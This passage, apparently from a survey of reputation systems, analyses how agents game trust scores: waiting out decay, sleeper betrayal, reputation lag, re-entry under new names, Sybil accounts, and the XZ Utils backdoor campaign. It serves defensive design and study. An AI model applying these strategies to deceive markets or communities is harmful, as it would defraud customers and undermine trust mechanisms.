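It then computes the usual Beta score, *μ*, and a confidence, *c*, that depends on how much evidence is left:

$$\mu = \frac{G+1}{G+B+2}, \qquad c = \frac{G+B}{G+B+3}$$

The published score is a mixture of *μ* and the neutral value 1/2:

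$$\text{score} = c\,\mu + (1-c)\,\tfrac{1}{2}$$

A score based on little evidence stays close to 0.5. One rating of 0 lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.458, which limits the damage a single false report can do.

In this example, an agent with 2 good and 18 bad ratings, all recent, goes idle. The last column shows an agent with the opposite record, 18 good and 2 bad, that goes idle for the same time.

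| Days idle | Good left | Bad left | Confidence | Score | Score with the opposite record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

After fifteen days, the reputation scores of an agent that failed nine customers in ten and one that satisfied nine in ten differ by only about 0.04. The bad agent would have needed 16 good ratings in a row to reach 0.5 by working rather than waiting.

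Waiting leaves the bad agent with almost no record instead of a bad one, so Cairn has little confidence in its score. When an agent asks for recommendations, Cairn leaves out every party whose confidence is below 0.3, and the bad agent falls below that threshold after about twelve days. Anyone who asks about it by name still gets the score, with the confidence attached, and must decide how to interpret it.

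That greatly helps an agent that then starts behaving well. Five good ratings on the first day would have raised its score only from 0.18 to 0.32. After fifteen idle days, the same five ratings raise it to 0.69, almost as high as the 0.72 of a genuine newcomer with five good ratings. The agent therefore gains nearly as much by waiting as it would by taking a new name, without the trouble of getting one.

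The wait also grows proportionally less than the number of ratings. An agent with ten times as many ratings, 20 good and 180 bad, reaches the same score of 0.48 only ten days later.

Saved scores work slightly against the idle agent. Chard and colleagues found that a customer who keeps a saved copy of a score sees no change until the next rating arrives, when all the accumulated decay appears at once. Only customers who look the score up again see it drift, and Chard and colleagues recommend that everyone do so for accuracy.

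### When nobody deals with a suspect

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring rule on simulated agents that repeatedly chose a peer, used it and rated the result. Some peers were "camouflaged", meaning they answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. The system caught 95% of these before the simulation ended. In the runs where agents chose peers in proportion to the peers' scores, a caught peer got little work, so its bad ratings faded. Agents then started using it again, it gave them wrong answers, and the system flagged it again.

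Each time an agent returns, it harms more customers. Under Cairn's formula, five failures in quick succession lower an agent's score from 0.5 to 0.28, and nine idle days bring it back to 0.48. At that rate, an agent can make about five bad deals every nine days for as long as new customers keep trying it. The simulated agents didn't plan this. They gave wrong answers whenever someone asked. An agent that timed its return could use the first few deals to collect good ratings.

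The obvious response is to refuse to deal with anyone whose record is bad. Chard and colleagues tried this too, with a filter that admitted only peers with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2. They measured how well the system then identified peers that always gave wrong answers, using a statistic known as F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged agents that really are guilty, with recall, the share of guilty agents that get flagged:

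$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If there are 20 liars and the system flags 10 agents, 8 of whom are liars, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.53. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1, and either low precision or low recall reduces the score.

F1 was 1.00 when agents chose peers at random, 0.94 when they chose in proportion to scores, and 0.07 with the filter. Even if every flag had been correct, an F1 of 0.07 would mean the system had caught fewer than one liar in 25. The filter stopped agents from using low-rated peers, so nobody produced the ratings that would have identified the liars.

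A liar that nobody uses isn't cheating anyone, so 0.07 doesn't measure the harm done. Random choice detected liars perfectly, but did so by continually sending customers to them. Because of the filter, the system can no longer tell a liar from an honest agent that had a bad start, or notice that either has changed. It also soon loses the knowledge it had, since the half-life is three days.

Whether an idle agent can benefit from this loss depends on how customers treat strangers. Its score rises towards 0.5 but never reaches it, and its confidence falls towards 0, so the strict filter never readmits it. But the filter also excludes newcomers, since their confidence starts at 0. To admit any new sellers, a market has to make an exception for parties without a record, and an agent that has waited long enough qualifies for it.

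### Coming back after removal

Some blockchains have faced this problem in practice, in the networks that carry messages between their computers. In a protocol called GossipSub, each computer scores its neighbours and drops any whose score becomes negative. According to *Formal Model-Driven Analysis of Resilience of GossipSub to Attacks from Misbehaving Peers* (Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues, 2022), a dropped neighbour then has to stay away for a set period and incurs a further penalty if it tries to return early.

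According to *On the Robustness of Gossip Protocols in Modern Blockchains* (2026), removing a neighbour wipes out the credit it had earned for long membership and fast delivery, but leaves its penalty for slow relaying in place. A neighbour that returns too soon is therefore worse off than one with no history. But the penalty shrinks at every interval and is set to zero once it is small enough. If it starts at 100, loses 10% per interval and counts as zero below 0.01, it is gone after 88 intervals. A penalty of 200 takes only six intervals longer.

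Blacklists of internet addresses provide evidence on how often offenders come back. Volunteers and companies publish these lists of addresses that have sent spam or attacked other computers, and remove the addresses after a while. *BLAG* (Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu, 2020) followed 157 such lists for 11 months in 2016. On average, 29.3% of the listed addresses left a list and later reappeared on the same one. The gap averaged nine days, and about 91% of the returns came within 30 days.

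These figures don't show how many attackers were waiting on purpose. Many of the addresses belong to hijacked computers, which criminals may use for spam one day and something else the next, so a gap could mean that nobody needed that machine. But Ramanathan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some attackers lie dormant to get off the lists and then resume. Either way, removal after a quiet week or two is weak evidence that the abuse is over.

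Keeping every address listed permanently would penalise innocent users, since owners clean their machines and some addresses were listed by mistake. When Ramanathan and colleagues compared the full history of each list with the legitimate visitors of three networks, the average list wrongly included less than 0.2% of them, but the worst included 9.8%. As a compromise, they let an address keep a score after it leaves a list. The score falls exponentially from the day of removal, and a separate check against each network's known visitors removes likely mistakes. Most returns come within a month, so a score that stays high for that long would catch most of them until attackers learn to wait two months.

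## Saving a good record for one large betrayal

A recovery rule influences only agents that still need their scores. An agent that will never use the same name again doesn't care how long it would take to regain trust. In Dellarocas's model, sellers make an effort to protect their future income. A seller making its last sale has no future income to lose, so even a permanent penalty wouldn't deter it.

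Such a seller still needs a good record first. Under a Beta score with a trust threshold of 0.95, it needs 18 good records and no bad ones. Designers can raise that number, but a sleeper normally profits from the honest sales that build its record. The damage depends mainly on how much the sleeper can take at once and how long it can keep cheating before others find out.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

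XZ Utils is a free compression program found on nearly every Linux system, and for years a single unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan became its co-maintainer by doing useful work, and then hid a backdoor in it. On several widely used versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins loads code from XZ Utils. The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those machines without logging in.

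The dates below come mostly from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends the project a first, harmless patch |
| February 2022 | Collin accepts a first change by Jia Tan |
| April to June 2022 | "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" complain by email about slow progress and press Collin to hand over the project |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin calls Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" |
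| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan adds a batch of changes to the project directly |
| 22 June 2023 | "Hans Jansen" submits a speed improvement that the backdoor later relies on |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Jia Tan hides the backdoor in test files and publishes version 5.6.0 |
| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.1, which gets rid of errors the backdoor had caused |
| 28–29 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, finds the backdoor and warns the public |

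The build-up took nearly 28 months, and the backdoor survived for less than five weeks after its release.

Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches for several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reports that only eight of the changes to XZ Utils were malicious. Collin relied on his own judgement rather than a numerical score, but a Beta score that counted every change equally would have hidden the attack. With 500 good records and eight bad ones, it would have been 0.98 even after someone had identified all eight malicious changes.

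Much of the good work took little effort. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translations than program code. They suspect that software produced the translations, because these covered so many languages. Jia Tan also answered users' questions, reviewed other people's code competently, and set up the project's account on GitHub, a site that hosts software, which gave Jia Tan control of the account.

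Complaints that appeared to come from users in 2022 also helped the attacker. The email addresses behind them appeared nowhere else on the internet, and the attacker probably invented them to make Collin feel that he was letting users down. Collin could not easily tell these complaints from real impatience, or Jia Tan from an enthusiastic volunteer. Przymus and Durieux note that maintainers who treat every eager newcomer as a suspect will drive away the help they need.

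Technical checks didn't stop the release either. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) points out that the release carried a genuine signature from a trusted maintainer, so a program that checked signatures would have accepted it. If the project had required two of three independent parties to sign each release, the attacker would have had to compromise a second party or get the backdoor past that party's inspection.

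Freund found the backdoor largely by luck. In his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) wrote that he had noticed errors from a testing tool and logins that used a lot of processor time. In *Half a Second*, Mastronardi (2026) writes that logins were delayed by about half a second and that nobody has ever identified the person or group behind Jia Tan. When Freund found it, the backdoor had reached only test versions of Linux distributions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

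Jia Tan may not have planned to leave. Version 5.6.1 made the backdoor harder to notice, and eight days before its discovery Collin proposed naming Jia Tan as a maintainer of related code in the Linux kernel. A recovery rule would have made no difference whether or not the backdoor was discovered. If it had stayed secret, Jia Tan's reputation would have stayed intact. Once Freund exposed it, GitHub suspended the account, and no amount of good work would have restored that reputation.

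### Profits in a simulated market

XZ Utils is a single case, and attackers who are never discovered don't appear in any record. Kerr and Cohen could measure how much betrayal earns because they ran the market themselves. Honest sellers, random cheats and strategic attackers competed in equal numbers, and buyers took 14 days to discover a fraud. An honest seller kept 25% of the price as profit, while a cheat shipped nothing and kept all of it, so a cheat could match an honest seller's profit with a quarter of the sales.

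Kerr and Cohen tested the Beta score and four other systems. TRAVOS also uses the beta distribution, but a buyer with enough experience of a seller ignores other people's reports. In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers learn only from their own purchases. Yu and Singh's model, which differs from the one described earlier, separately tracks how strongly a buyer believes that a seller will cheat, how strongly it believes that the seller won't, and how much it doesn't know. Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own design, makes sellers put up units of trust to cover each sale.

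In the reputation lag attack, a seller delivers honestly for 45 days, cheats for 15 and then switches to new accounts. Most of the frauds take place before the first victim finds out. If sales stayed at $100 a day, an honest seller would earn $1,500 over the 60 days. The attacker would earn $1,125 from the honest period and $1,500 from the frauds, for a total of $2,625, or 1.75 times as much.

In a value imbalance attack, a seller delivers small orders and cheats on large ones, keeping the ratio of honest to dishonest sales high enough that it never has to abandon its account.

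The re-entry attack is a form of whitewashing in which the seller never delivers anything.

The table shows each attacker's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's profit in the same market. Each simulation lasted 1,000 days, and the figures cover the last 500, when sales had stabilized.

| Strategy | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
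| Random cheating | 122% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Reputation lag | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
| Value imbalance | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
| Re-entry | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
| All three attacks at once | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 723% | 578% |

The reputation lag attack did worse than honest selling under Beta and TRAVOS. Under Beta, the attackers sold 26% as much as honest sellers. The attack worked the first time, but when the attackers returned with new accounts, buyers already knew which sellers were honest and preferred them to strangers. Having many proven sellers therefore gives a market some protection against repeat attacks, but none against the first.

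TRAVOS did much worse than the Beta score against value imbalance, although the two use similar mathematics. Kerr and Cohen suggest that buyers with good experiences of a seller stopped listening to others' warnings, so each had to discover the change for itself. Basic Trunits resisted this attack because it adjusts a seller's balance in proportion to the value of each sale.

The high profits from re-entry are largely due to the market's rules. An honest seller could supply at most ten of the 1,000 products, but a seller that delivered nothing could advertise all of them. The attackers' offers crowded out the honest ones, and buyers had trouble finding reliable sellers. In a separate test, sellers who delivered every order but listed their goods under many accounts earned three to five times as much as ordinary honest sellers. Charging for listings would probably reduce the profits from both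 re-entry and using many accounts.

The percentages also exaggerate the gains, because the attackers took sales away from the honest sellers used for comparison. A figure of 300% doesn't mean that a seller who switched from honesty to fraud would triple its income. However, Kerr and Cohen didn't try to optimise the attack settings, such as the 45 and 15 days, so a careful attacker might do better.

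The sellers ran all three attacks at once on separate accounts, so they didn't need to know which system they were attacking. An account that attracted no buyers cost nothing, so failed attacks didn't reduce the profit from successful ones. This strategy beat honest selling under every system.

Kerr and Cohen say that exit, meaning cheating just before leaving the market, is extremely hard to prevent, but they give no profit figures for it, and their attackers always stayed in the market. The market's own numbers allow a rough estimate of the gain. A seller with $100 a day in sales earns $25 a day by trading honestly. If it stops delivering, it collects $1,400 in the 14 days before the first buyer finds out, as much as it would earn in 56 days of honest trade. A seller that can attract extra orders before leaving gets more.

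### Cheating faster than the news travels

In *The Reputation Lag Attack*, Sirur and Muller criticise how Kerr and Cohen tested delay. They regard the re-entry attack as a lag attack without the honest phase, because it also profits from the time before victims report. They also point out that each buyer took 14 days to discover a fraud, but the news then reached everyone at once. In many networks, some participants hear about a fraud long before others do.

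In their own model, users pass on what they know at random times, and some pairs talk more often than others. At each opportunity, the attacker can treat a user well, cheat a user or do nothing. Each user counts the good and bad acts it has heard of and refuses to deal with the attacker if the balance is too poor. A reputation lag attack succeeds when a user accepts a deal that it would have refused if it had known everything the other users knew.

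Suppose ten users will each deal with anyone who has at least as many good acts as bad ones. The attacker does three good acts, and everyone hears about them. If news of each fraud spreads instantly, the attacker can cheat four times before everyone refuses to deal with it. If the users never talk to one another again, it can cheat each of them four times, or 40 times in all.

Sirur and Muller prove that an attacker does best by doing all its good acts first, then waiting, and then cheating as much as possible. If a plan puts a fraud just before a good act, swapping the two gives news of the good act more time to spread and news of the fraud less, so no user thinks worse of the attacker than before. Repeating such swaps turns any plan in which users accept every deal into one with all the good acts at the start. A sleeper attack is therefore the best way to exploit slow news, provided users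 weigh old and new acts equally.

If good records fade, the attacker loses some of its reputation while it waits for the news to spread. Sirur and Muller therefore suggest fading as a simple defence, but a short memory also makes trust quicker to regain, as it does under Cairn.

Faster communication is a safer remedy. Once everyone has learned of an attacker's good record and the attacker has started cheating, more frequent contact between users never improves its chances and may reduce them. In Kerr and Cohen's market, halving the 14-day delay would halve what a departing seller could collect before the first complaint.

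Planning the best attack can be very hard. Sirur and Muller prove that deciding whether an attacker can carry out a given number of frauds is NP-hard, even if the attacker knows in advance when every user will talk to every other. This means that computer scientists expect no method to solve every case in a reasonable time. The difficulty offers little protection, because an attacker doesn't need the best possible plan. Kerr and Cohen's sellers made money with settings that nobody had optimised.

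### When a better reputation increases temptation

A good reputation attracts business, which gives an agent more to lose and more to steal. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli work out which effect is stronger. They describe an agent's reputation by two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, *F*, is how well customers rate the agent, and the maturity, *M*, is how much evidence supports that rating. A perfect rating from three customers has a high level but low maturity.

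Together, these determine the volume of business, *v*, that customers entrust to the agent in each period. In their numerical examples,

$$v = \sqrt{F \times M}$$

so an agent with a perfect rating but a maturity of only 0.04 gets a fifth of the maximum volume.

An honest agent earns a fee, *f*, on each unit of business. A dishonest one can take a larger share, *θ*, of everything customers have entrusted to it in that period, but it must then start again with a damaged reputation and pay a fixed cost, *κ*. The agent compares the two options using a discount factor, which Gatta and colleagues write as *β*.

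The comparison is simplest when reputation changes very slowly, so that the volume of business stays almost constant. An agent that remains honest earns *f v* now, *β f v* in the next period, *β*<sup>2</sup> *f v* in the one after that, and so on. The total is

$$\frac{f\,v}{1-\beta}$$

An agent that steals gets *θv* at once, pays *κ*, and has a new start worth some amount *K*. If every thief restarts from the same low level, *K* doesn't depend on how good its reputation was. The temptation to steal is the difference between the two options:

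$$\text{temptation} = \left(\theta - \frac{f}{1-\beta}\right)v \;-\; \kappa \;+\; K$$

Only the first term depends on the agent's current reputation. If the bracket is positive, each additional unit of business makes theft more attractive. This happens when

$$\theta\,(1-\beta) > f$$

In the main numerical example, *θ* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.06, so the condition is 1 − *β* > 0.0857, or *β* below about 0.914. At a discount factor of 0.9, the future fees on one unit of business are worth 0.06/0.1 = 0.60 today, less than the 0.70 that the agent could steal. At 0.95 they are worth 1.20, more than the 0.70, so a better reputation makes the agent more reluctant to steal.

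The condition shows whether temptation rises with reputation, but whether the agent steals also depends on the cost of starting again. The example sets this cost at 0.05 and gives a new identity a volume of 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no deposit at risk, theft is worthwhile under the formula once volume exceeds about 0.45. An agent whose reputation is slowly improving would therefore deal honestly until it reached a little under half the maximum volume, and then take everything. At a discount factor of 0.91, temptation still grows with reputation, but the restart cost outweighs it even at maximum volume.

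A discount factor of 0.914 corresponds to an interest rate of about 9.4% per period. That would be plausible if a period lasted a year and the agent could steal a year's worth of business at once. If the agent holds only a day's or a week's business at a time, ordinary impatience is far too weak to produce such a low discount factor, and the agent would also need a reason to expect its income to end soon. For example, if it values future money fully but has a one-in-ten chance of closing down in each period, its effective discount factor is 0.9, which is low enough for temptation to rise with reputation again.

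An agent that is certain to leave effectively has a discount factor of zero. The condition becomes *θ* > *f*, which holds whenever stealing a customer's money pays more than the fee for handling it honestly. Agents with the best reputations then have the most to gain from a final theft.

The simple formula becomes less accurate as reputation changes faster. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically and found that it closely matched the formula when reputation moved 0.1% of the way towards its new value each period. At 10% or 20%, the two differed more, and temptation could rise with reputation in some ranges and fall in others. The model also leaves out chance, so an honest agent never gets a bad rating by accident and a thief never escapes the consequences. The exact numbers therefore matter less than the comparison between one large theft and a stream of future fees.

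### Losing part of a record or all of it

How much an agent loses after a theft depends on the recovery rule, which matters if the agent intends to keep operating. Gatta and colleagues compare two rules. Under the lenient one, the agent keeps its identity and the theft counts as one bad rating, so its rating falls a little but the evidence behind its reputation survives. Under the strict rule, the agent starts again with almost no rating and almost no record.

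Suppose that level and maturity both stand at 0.9, so that volume is also 0.9, and each period moves them 10% of the way to their new values. A theft brings a rating of zero. Using the formulas from the numerical example, the two rules give these results:

| | Level | Maturity | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After it, lenient rule | 0.81 | 0.905 | 0.86 |
| After it, strict rule | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

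The thief loses only about 5% of its business under the lenient rule. Its maturity even rises slightly, because maturity measures how much customers have dealt with the agent, whether or not they were satisfied. Under the strict rule, the thief loses almost 99% of its business.

The agent takes this into account before deciding whether to steal. The immediate gain from theft is the same under both rules, and so is the value of staying honest if future opportunities are held fixed. The only difference is the value of the business that survives, so the lenient rule increases temptation by

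$$\beta \times \left(\text{value after partial loss} - \text{value after full reset}\right)$$

This is never negative as long as the thief keeps a record at least as good as a full reset would leave. An agent with a long history benefits most, because it has the most to keep. A rule that forgives an established agent more readily than a newcomer therefore weakens deterrence where the possible theft is largest.

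In practice, a lenient rule also makes later thefts more attractive, so future opportunities aren't fixed. The numerical solutions allow for this. Across the discount factors tested, a full reset generally left fewer combinations of level and maturity at which theft was the better choice.

The model has no accidents, so the strict rule appears harmless to honest agents. In a real market, an honest agent that failed one customer through bad luck would also lose 99% of its business if nobody could tell the failure from a theft. A partial loss of reputation would harm that agent much less. A designer can avoid some of this harm by reserving the full reset for offences that are hard to commit by accident, such as disappearing with customers' money.

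Neither rule affects the agent that leaves for good. It takes the same amount under both and never experiences the penalty.

### Raters who are honest at first

Sleepers can also betray people through the ratings they give. A rater might review sellers honestly until buyers trust its opinion, and then recommend a fraudulent partner. Researchers call this a camouflage attack, and designers often test their systems against it. *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2016) found that it is far from the most harmful thing a dishonest rater can do.

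They measured harm by how little a user can learn from the ratings. Each rating is a yes or no about a seller that is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating from someone known to be honest gives the user one bit of information, which is enough to tell whether the seller is good. A rating from someone who always lies is just as informative if the user knows about the lying, because the user can reverse it.

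Suppose that half of all raters are honest, and a user gets five ratings from one rater, learning after each whether it was true. The dishonest raters tell the truth at first and then lie every time. According to the formula that Wang and colleagues derive, the user gets four of the five possible bits of information. The user loses one bit to uncertainty about which kind of rater it has, but after the first lie it can reverse every later rating. The harm is the same whenever the lying starts, even if the rater lies from the beginning.

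The most harmful raters answer at random, except that they never tell the truth all five times. The user can neither trust their answers nor reverse them, and gets only about 1.5 bits of information. Even at the start, these raters lie slightly more often than they tell the truth. When users can't check past ratings, an honest start gives a dishonest rater no advantage, because nobody can tell that it was honest.

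These results assume that the buyer knows how many raters are dishonest and how they behave. A buyer who believes any rater with a good record can't reverse the lies, and a camouflage attack could do that buyer great harm. The measure also gives every rating equal weight, so a lie about a $5 book counts as much as one about a $100,000 painting. Wang and colleagues exclude sellers from their analysis, and a seller that saves its only fraud for the painting tells no later lies that buyers could reverse.

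## Escaping a bad record by taking a new identity

A penalty attached to a name works only while its owner keeps the name. If an offender can return as a stranger, no recovery rule can leave it worse off than a newcomer, apart from what it costs to become one:

$$\text{prospects after any punishment} \;\geq\; \text{a newcomer's prospects} \;-\; \text{cost of a new identity}$$

"Prospects" means all future income, with later amounts reduced by the discount factor. Making a punishment harsher than this limit has no effect, because the offender leaves instead of serving it. In Kerr and Cohen's market, both terms on the right favoured the re-entry attackers, because buyers would try newcomers and accounts were free.

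A newcomer with no record has a Beta score of 0.5, while an offender with 2 good records and 6 bad ones has a score of 0.3. If the trust threshold is 0.85, the offender needs 37 good deals in a row to reach it under the old name, but only 5 under a new one.

Comparing a seller's current score with a newcomer's understates the temptation to take a new identity. A seller with 18 good records and 6 bad ones has a score of 0.73, well above a newcomer's, but still needs 21 more good deals to reach a threshold of 0.85. With the Beta score, any party whose raw success rate is below the threshold can reach it sooner under a new name, including honest sellers who have had a run of bad luck.

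### A repeated game with disposable names

Distrusting all newcomers, the natural response, also discourages honest people from taking part. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a newspaper report about an online support group for parents of premature babies. A supposed 15-year-old had deceived its 400 or so members for months. Afterwards the group began checking that members had premature babies, many parents stopped posting, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

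Friedman and Resnick used a simple game to work out how much of this loss is unavoidable. In each period, players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Each act of cheating therefore gives the cheater 1 more, leaves the partner with 2 less and lowers the total by 1.

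After each period, new players replace a fraction *α* of the existing ones, so a player stays for 1/*α* periods on average. Players don't know in advance when they will leave, so they can't plan a final betrayal as a sleeper would. They can see everything a partner has done under its current name but can't see its earlier names, and a new name is free.

If names are permanent, a very mild punishment is enough to deter cheating. Everyone cooperates, except with a partner who broke this rule in the previous period, so an offender regains full trust after one period. A cheat gains 1 and then loses 2 in the next period if it is still in the game, so cheating doesn't raise its expected payoff unless more than half the players leave each period. If players accidentally press the wrong key 1% of the time, the average payoff is still at least 0.98.

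This rule fails when new names are free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer, and everyone cooperates with newcomers. The players could instead agree to all cheat forever once anyone has cheated, a punishment nobody can escape by changing names. But then a single mistake, or one malicious player, ends all cooperation. Limiting the collective punishment to a few periods doesn't help in a large population, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

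### Why newcomers have to pay

The rule that works is called "paying your dues". Veterans cooperate with each other, as do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes cheats. A public random signal determines when the veteran may cheat, so everyone can tell permitted cheating from an offence. An offender has to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

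Veterans need to cheat newcomers just often enough to deter offences. Ignoring accidents, an offender remains in the game with probability 1 − *α*. As a newcomer, it then meets a veteran with probability 1 − *α* and loses 2 if the veteran cheats. With probability *α* it meets another newcomer, whom it could have cheated for a gain of 1 if it had still been a veteran. If *q* is the chance that veterans cheat newcomers in a given period, the expected loss equals the gain from an offence when

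$$(1-\alpha)\,q\,\bigl[\,2(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,\bigr] = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

The average payoff falls from 1 to

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

| Average stay | Share of players replaced per period | Chance that a veteran cheats a newcomer | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 periods | 2% | 52% | 1.0% |
| 10 periods | 10% | 58% | 5.3% |
| 5 periods | 20% | 69% | 11.1% |

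In all three cases, each player loses about half a unit over its whole stay. The loss per period rises with turnover because more of the population is new at any time.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better than mistreating newcomers, although it seems wasteful to mistreat people who have done nothing wrong. They first show that veterans' average expected payoff must exceed newcomers' by enough that losing veteran status outweighs the gain from cheating. They then show that players can't create this gap by mistreating newcomers only right after somebody has cheated. A large population always has some accidental offences, so adding a deliberate one hardly changes how the next newcomers fare.

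The second step is to find the least wasteful way to create the gap between veterans and newcomers. When a veteran cheats a newcomer, the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses, and both the gain and the loss widen the gap. Rules that make newcomers start with small deals also hold them back, but they give veterans nothing, so they waste more for the same deterrence.

Players could waive the dues after any period without an offence, but with 1,000 players and a 1% rate of accidents, fewer than one period in 20,000 would qualify. The proof covers populations in which fewer than 30% of players leave each period and mistakes are rare but still numerous in total each period. In a small club, by contrast, if one member is expelled on Monday and a stranger applies on Tuesday, the others can guess that they are the same person.

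In practice, newcomers' dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, but shipped to established buyers at once. Among people who traded cards for the game Magic online, the party without a reputation had to send its card first and risk getting nothing in return.

### Entry fees and permanent names

An entry fee is a more explicit form of dues, and it need not waste anything if the money goes to good use. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang calculate how much a new identity must cost to deter cheating when everyone else plays tit-for-tat. In their example, a player gets 5 for cheating a cooperative partner, 3 for mutual cooperation, and 1 for mutual cheating. If there is a 90% chance of another round, a cost above 2/0.9, or about 2.2, makes constant cheating under new names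 less profitable than cooperating.

A player that has already cheated will still buy a new name if it costs less than 4, because the new name lets it earn 5 from a trusting partner instead of 1 from a wary one. A fee of 3 therefore deters a player that plans ahead but does not stop a caught offender from whitewashing.

Fees work less well when some people are richer than others. Friedman and Resnick consider poor players and wealthy players who value money a hundredth as much. If players stay for ten periods on average, full cooperation is worth 10 to each of them. A fee would then have to be about 111 to deter the wealthy from cheating, and no poor player would pay that to join. A lower fee might still exclude some of the poor without deterring the wealthy.

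Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which a trusted intermediary checks each applicant's identity and issues one irreplaceable "once-in-a-lifetime" name for a particular community. People may still use ordinary names, but everyone treats those with suspicion, so in equilibrium nobody uses them. The mild one-period punishment then works again, and newcomers don't have to accept poor treatment at first.

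The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the cryptography to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant seals a letter with a chosen name on it inside, and the intermediary signs the outside after checking that this person has never applied before. The signature comes through onto the letter, which the applicant later shows as proof. An intermediary could still match names to people by watching which names start taking part just after someone applies, so a cautious applicant waits a while before taking part.

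Someone can still get several names by borrowing friends' identities. The intermediary also has to decide how much one name should cover. If it covers all online auctions, a trader's bad record applies in all of them, but people who buy toys from the trader can also see what else the trader sells. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* adds that the method needs an institution able to verify identities, which a network of cheap sensors, for example, may not have. The method also assumes that it is clear what counts as one person, which is harder to decide for AI agents that their owners can copy.

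### When a newcomer penalty is worth its cost

When users can change their names, a designer has to decide whether penalising newcomers does more good than harm. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues studied this in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (2004), which models networks where some users share files and others only take them. Each user has a private level of generosity and contributes if it exceeds the current burden of contributing. That burden falls as more users contribute, from 2 when half of them do to 1 when they all do.

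If generosity is spread evenly between 0 and 5, the network can settle at about 72% contributors, because the cost of contributing is then 1.38 and about 72% of users have generosity above that. If the maximum generosity is below 4, no such balance exists, and each user who stops contributing raises the cost for the rest until nobody contributes.

Giving free-riders worse service can prevent this collapse, as long as they can't escape by rejoining. If they can, the network has to give all newcomers worse service too. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that this reduces overall performance significantly only when turnover is high. In a later version of the work (2006), they found such a penalty effective in many scenarios.

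Whether a penalty on newcomers is worthwhile depends on turnover, because each newcomer pays it once while all members benefit from the deterrence in every period. Suppose the penalty costs each newcomer $2 and prevents free-riding that would cost the average member $0.30 per period. If 5% of members are new in each period, the penalty costs an average of $0.10 per member per period, a third of what it saves. At 15% it breaks even, and at 30% it costs twice what it saves.

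The penalty must also be large enough. Feldman and Chuang modelled users who help anyone with a good record and help strangers with some fixed probability. These users could outcompete whitewashers only if that probability was below one half, and even then not always. The one-half threshold depends on the assumption that half of all users start out with a good record. Helping strangers this rarely also means that honest users, who are often strangers to one another, get less help from each other, even after the last whitewasher has gone.

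A more flexible policy is to treat strangers according to how recent strangers have behaved. Newcomers get good service as long as most of them behave well. In simulations for *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman and colleagues found that this policy nearly eliminated whitewashing. It does little to deter the first few whitewashers, since one person's conduct hardly changes the average. Whitewashing becomes unprofitable once many people do it, but honest newcomers who arrive then also get poor service.

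### Accounts that vouch for one another

Newcomer penalties depend on a new name starting at the bottom. An offender that can open many accounts may be able to skip this stage, because five fake customers can supply the five good records it needs to reach 0.85.

Many reputation systems try to prevent this by giving more weight to ratings from well-rated parties. They treat the ratings as a network in which each link records how much one party trusts another. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric method of this kind is safe from Sybil attacks. A method is symmetric if a party's score depends only on the pattern of links, not on who anyone is. PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages, is symmetric.

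A simple attack defeats any symmetric reputation method. Suppose a market has 1,000 traders, and one with a bad rating opens 1,000 fake accounts and makes them rate one another exactly as the real traders do. The network now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric method must give the fake copy of the most trusted trader the same score as the original. The attacker can then trade under that copy's name.

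An attacker doesn't always need so many accounts. According to Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, the impossibility holds even if each attacker can add only one account, at least when the aim is to rise in the ranking. So every symmetric method has some network in which one extra account helps, though it may not help in every network, and the gain may be small.

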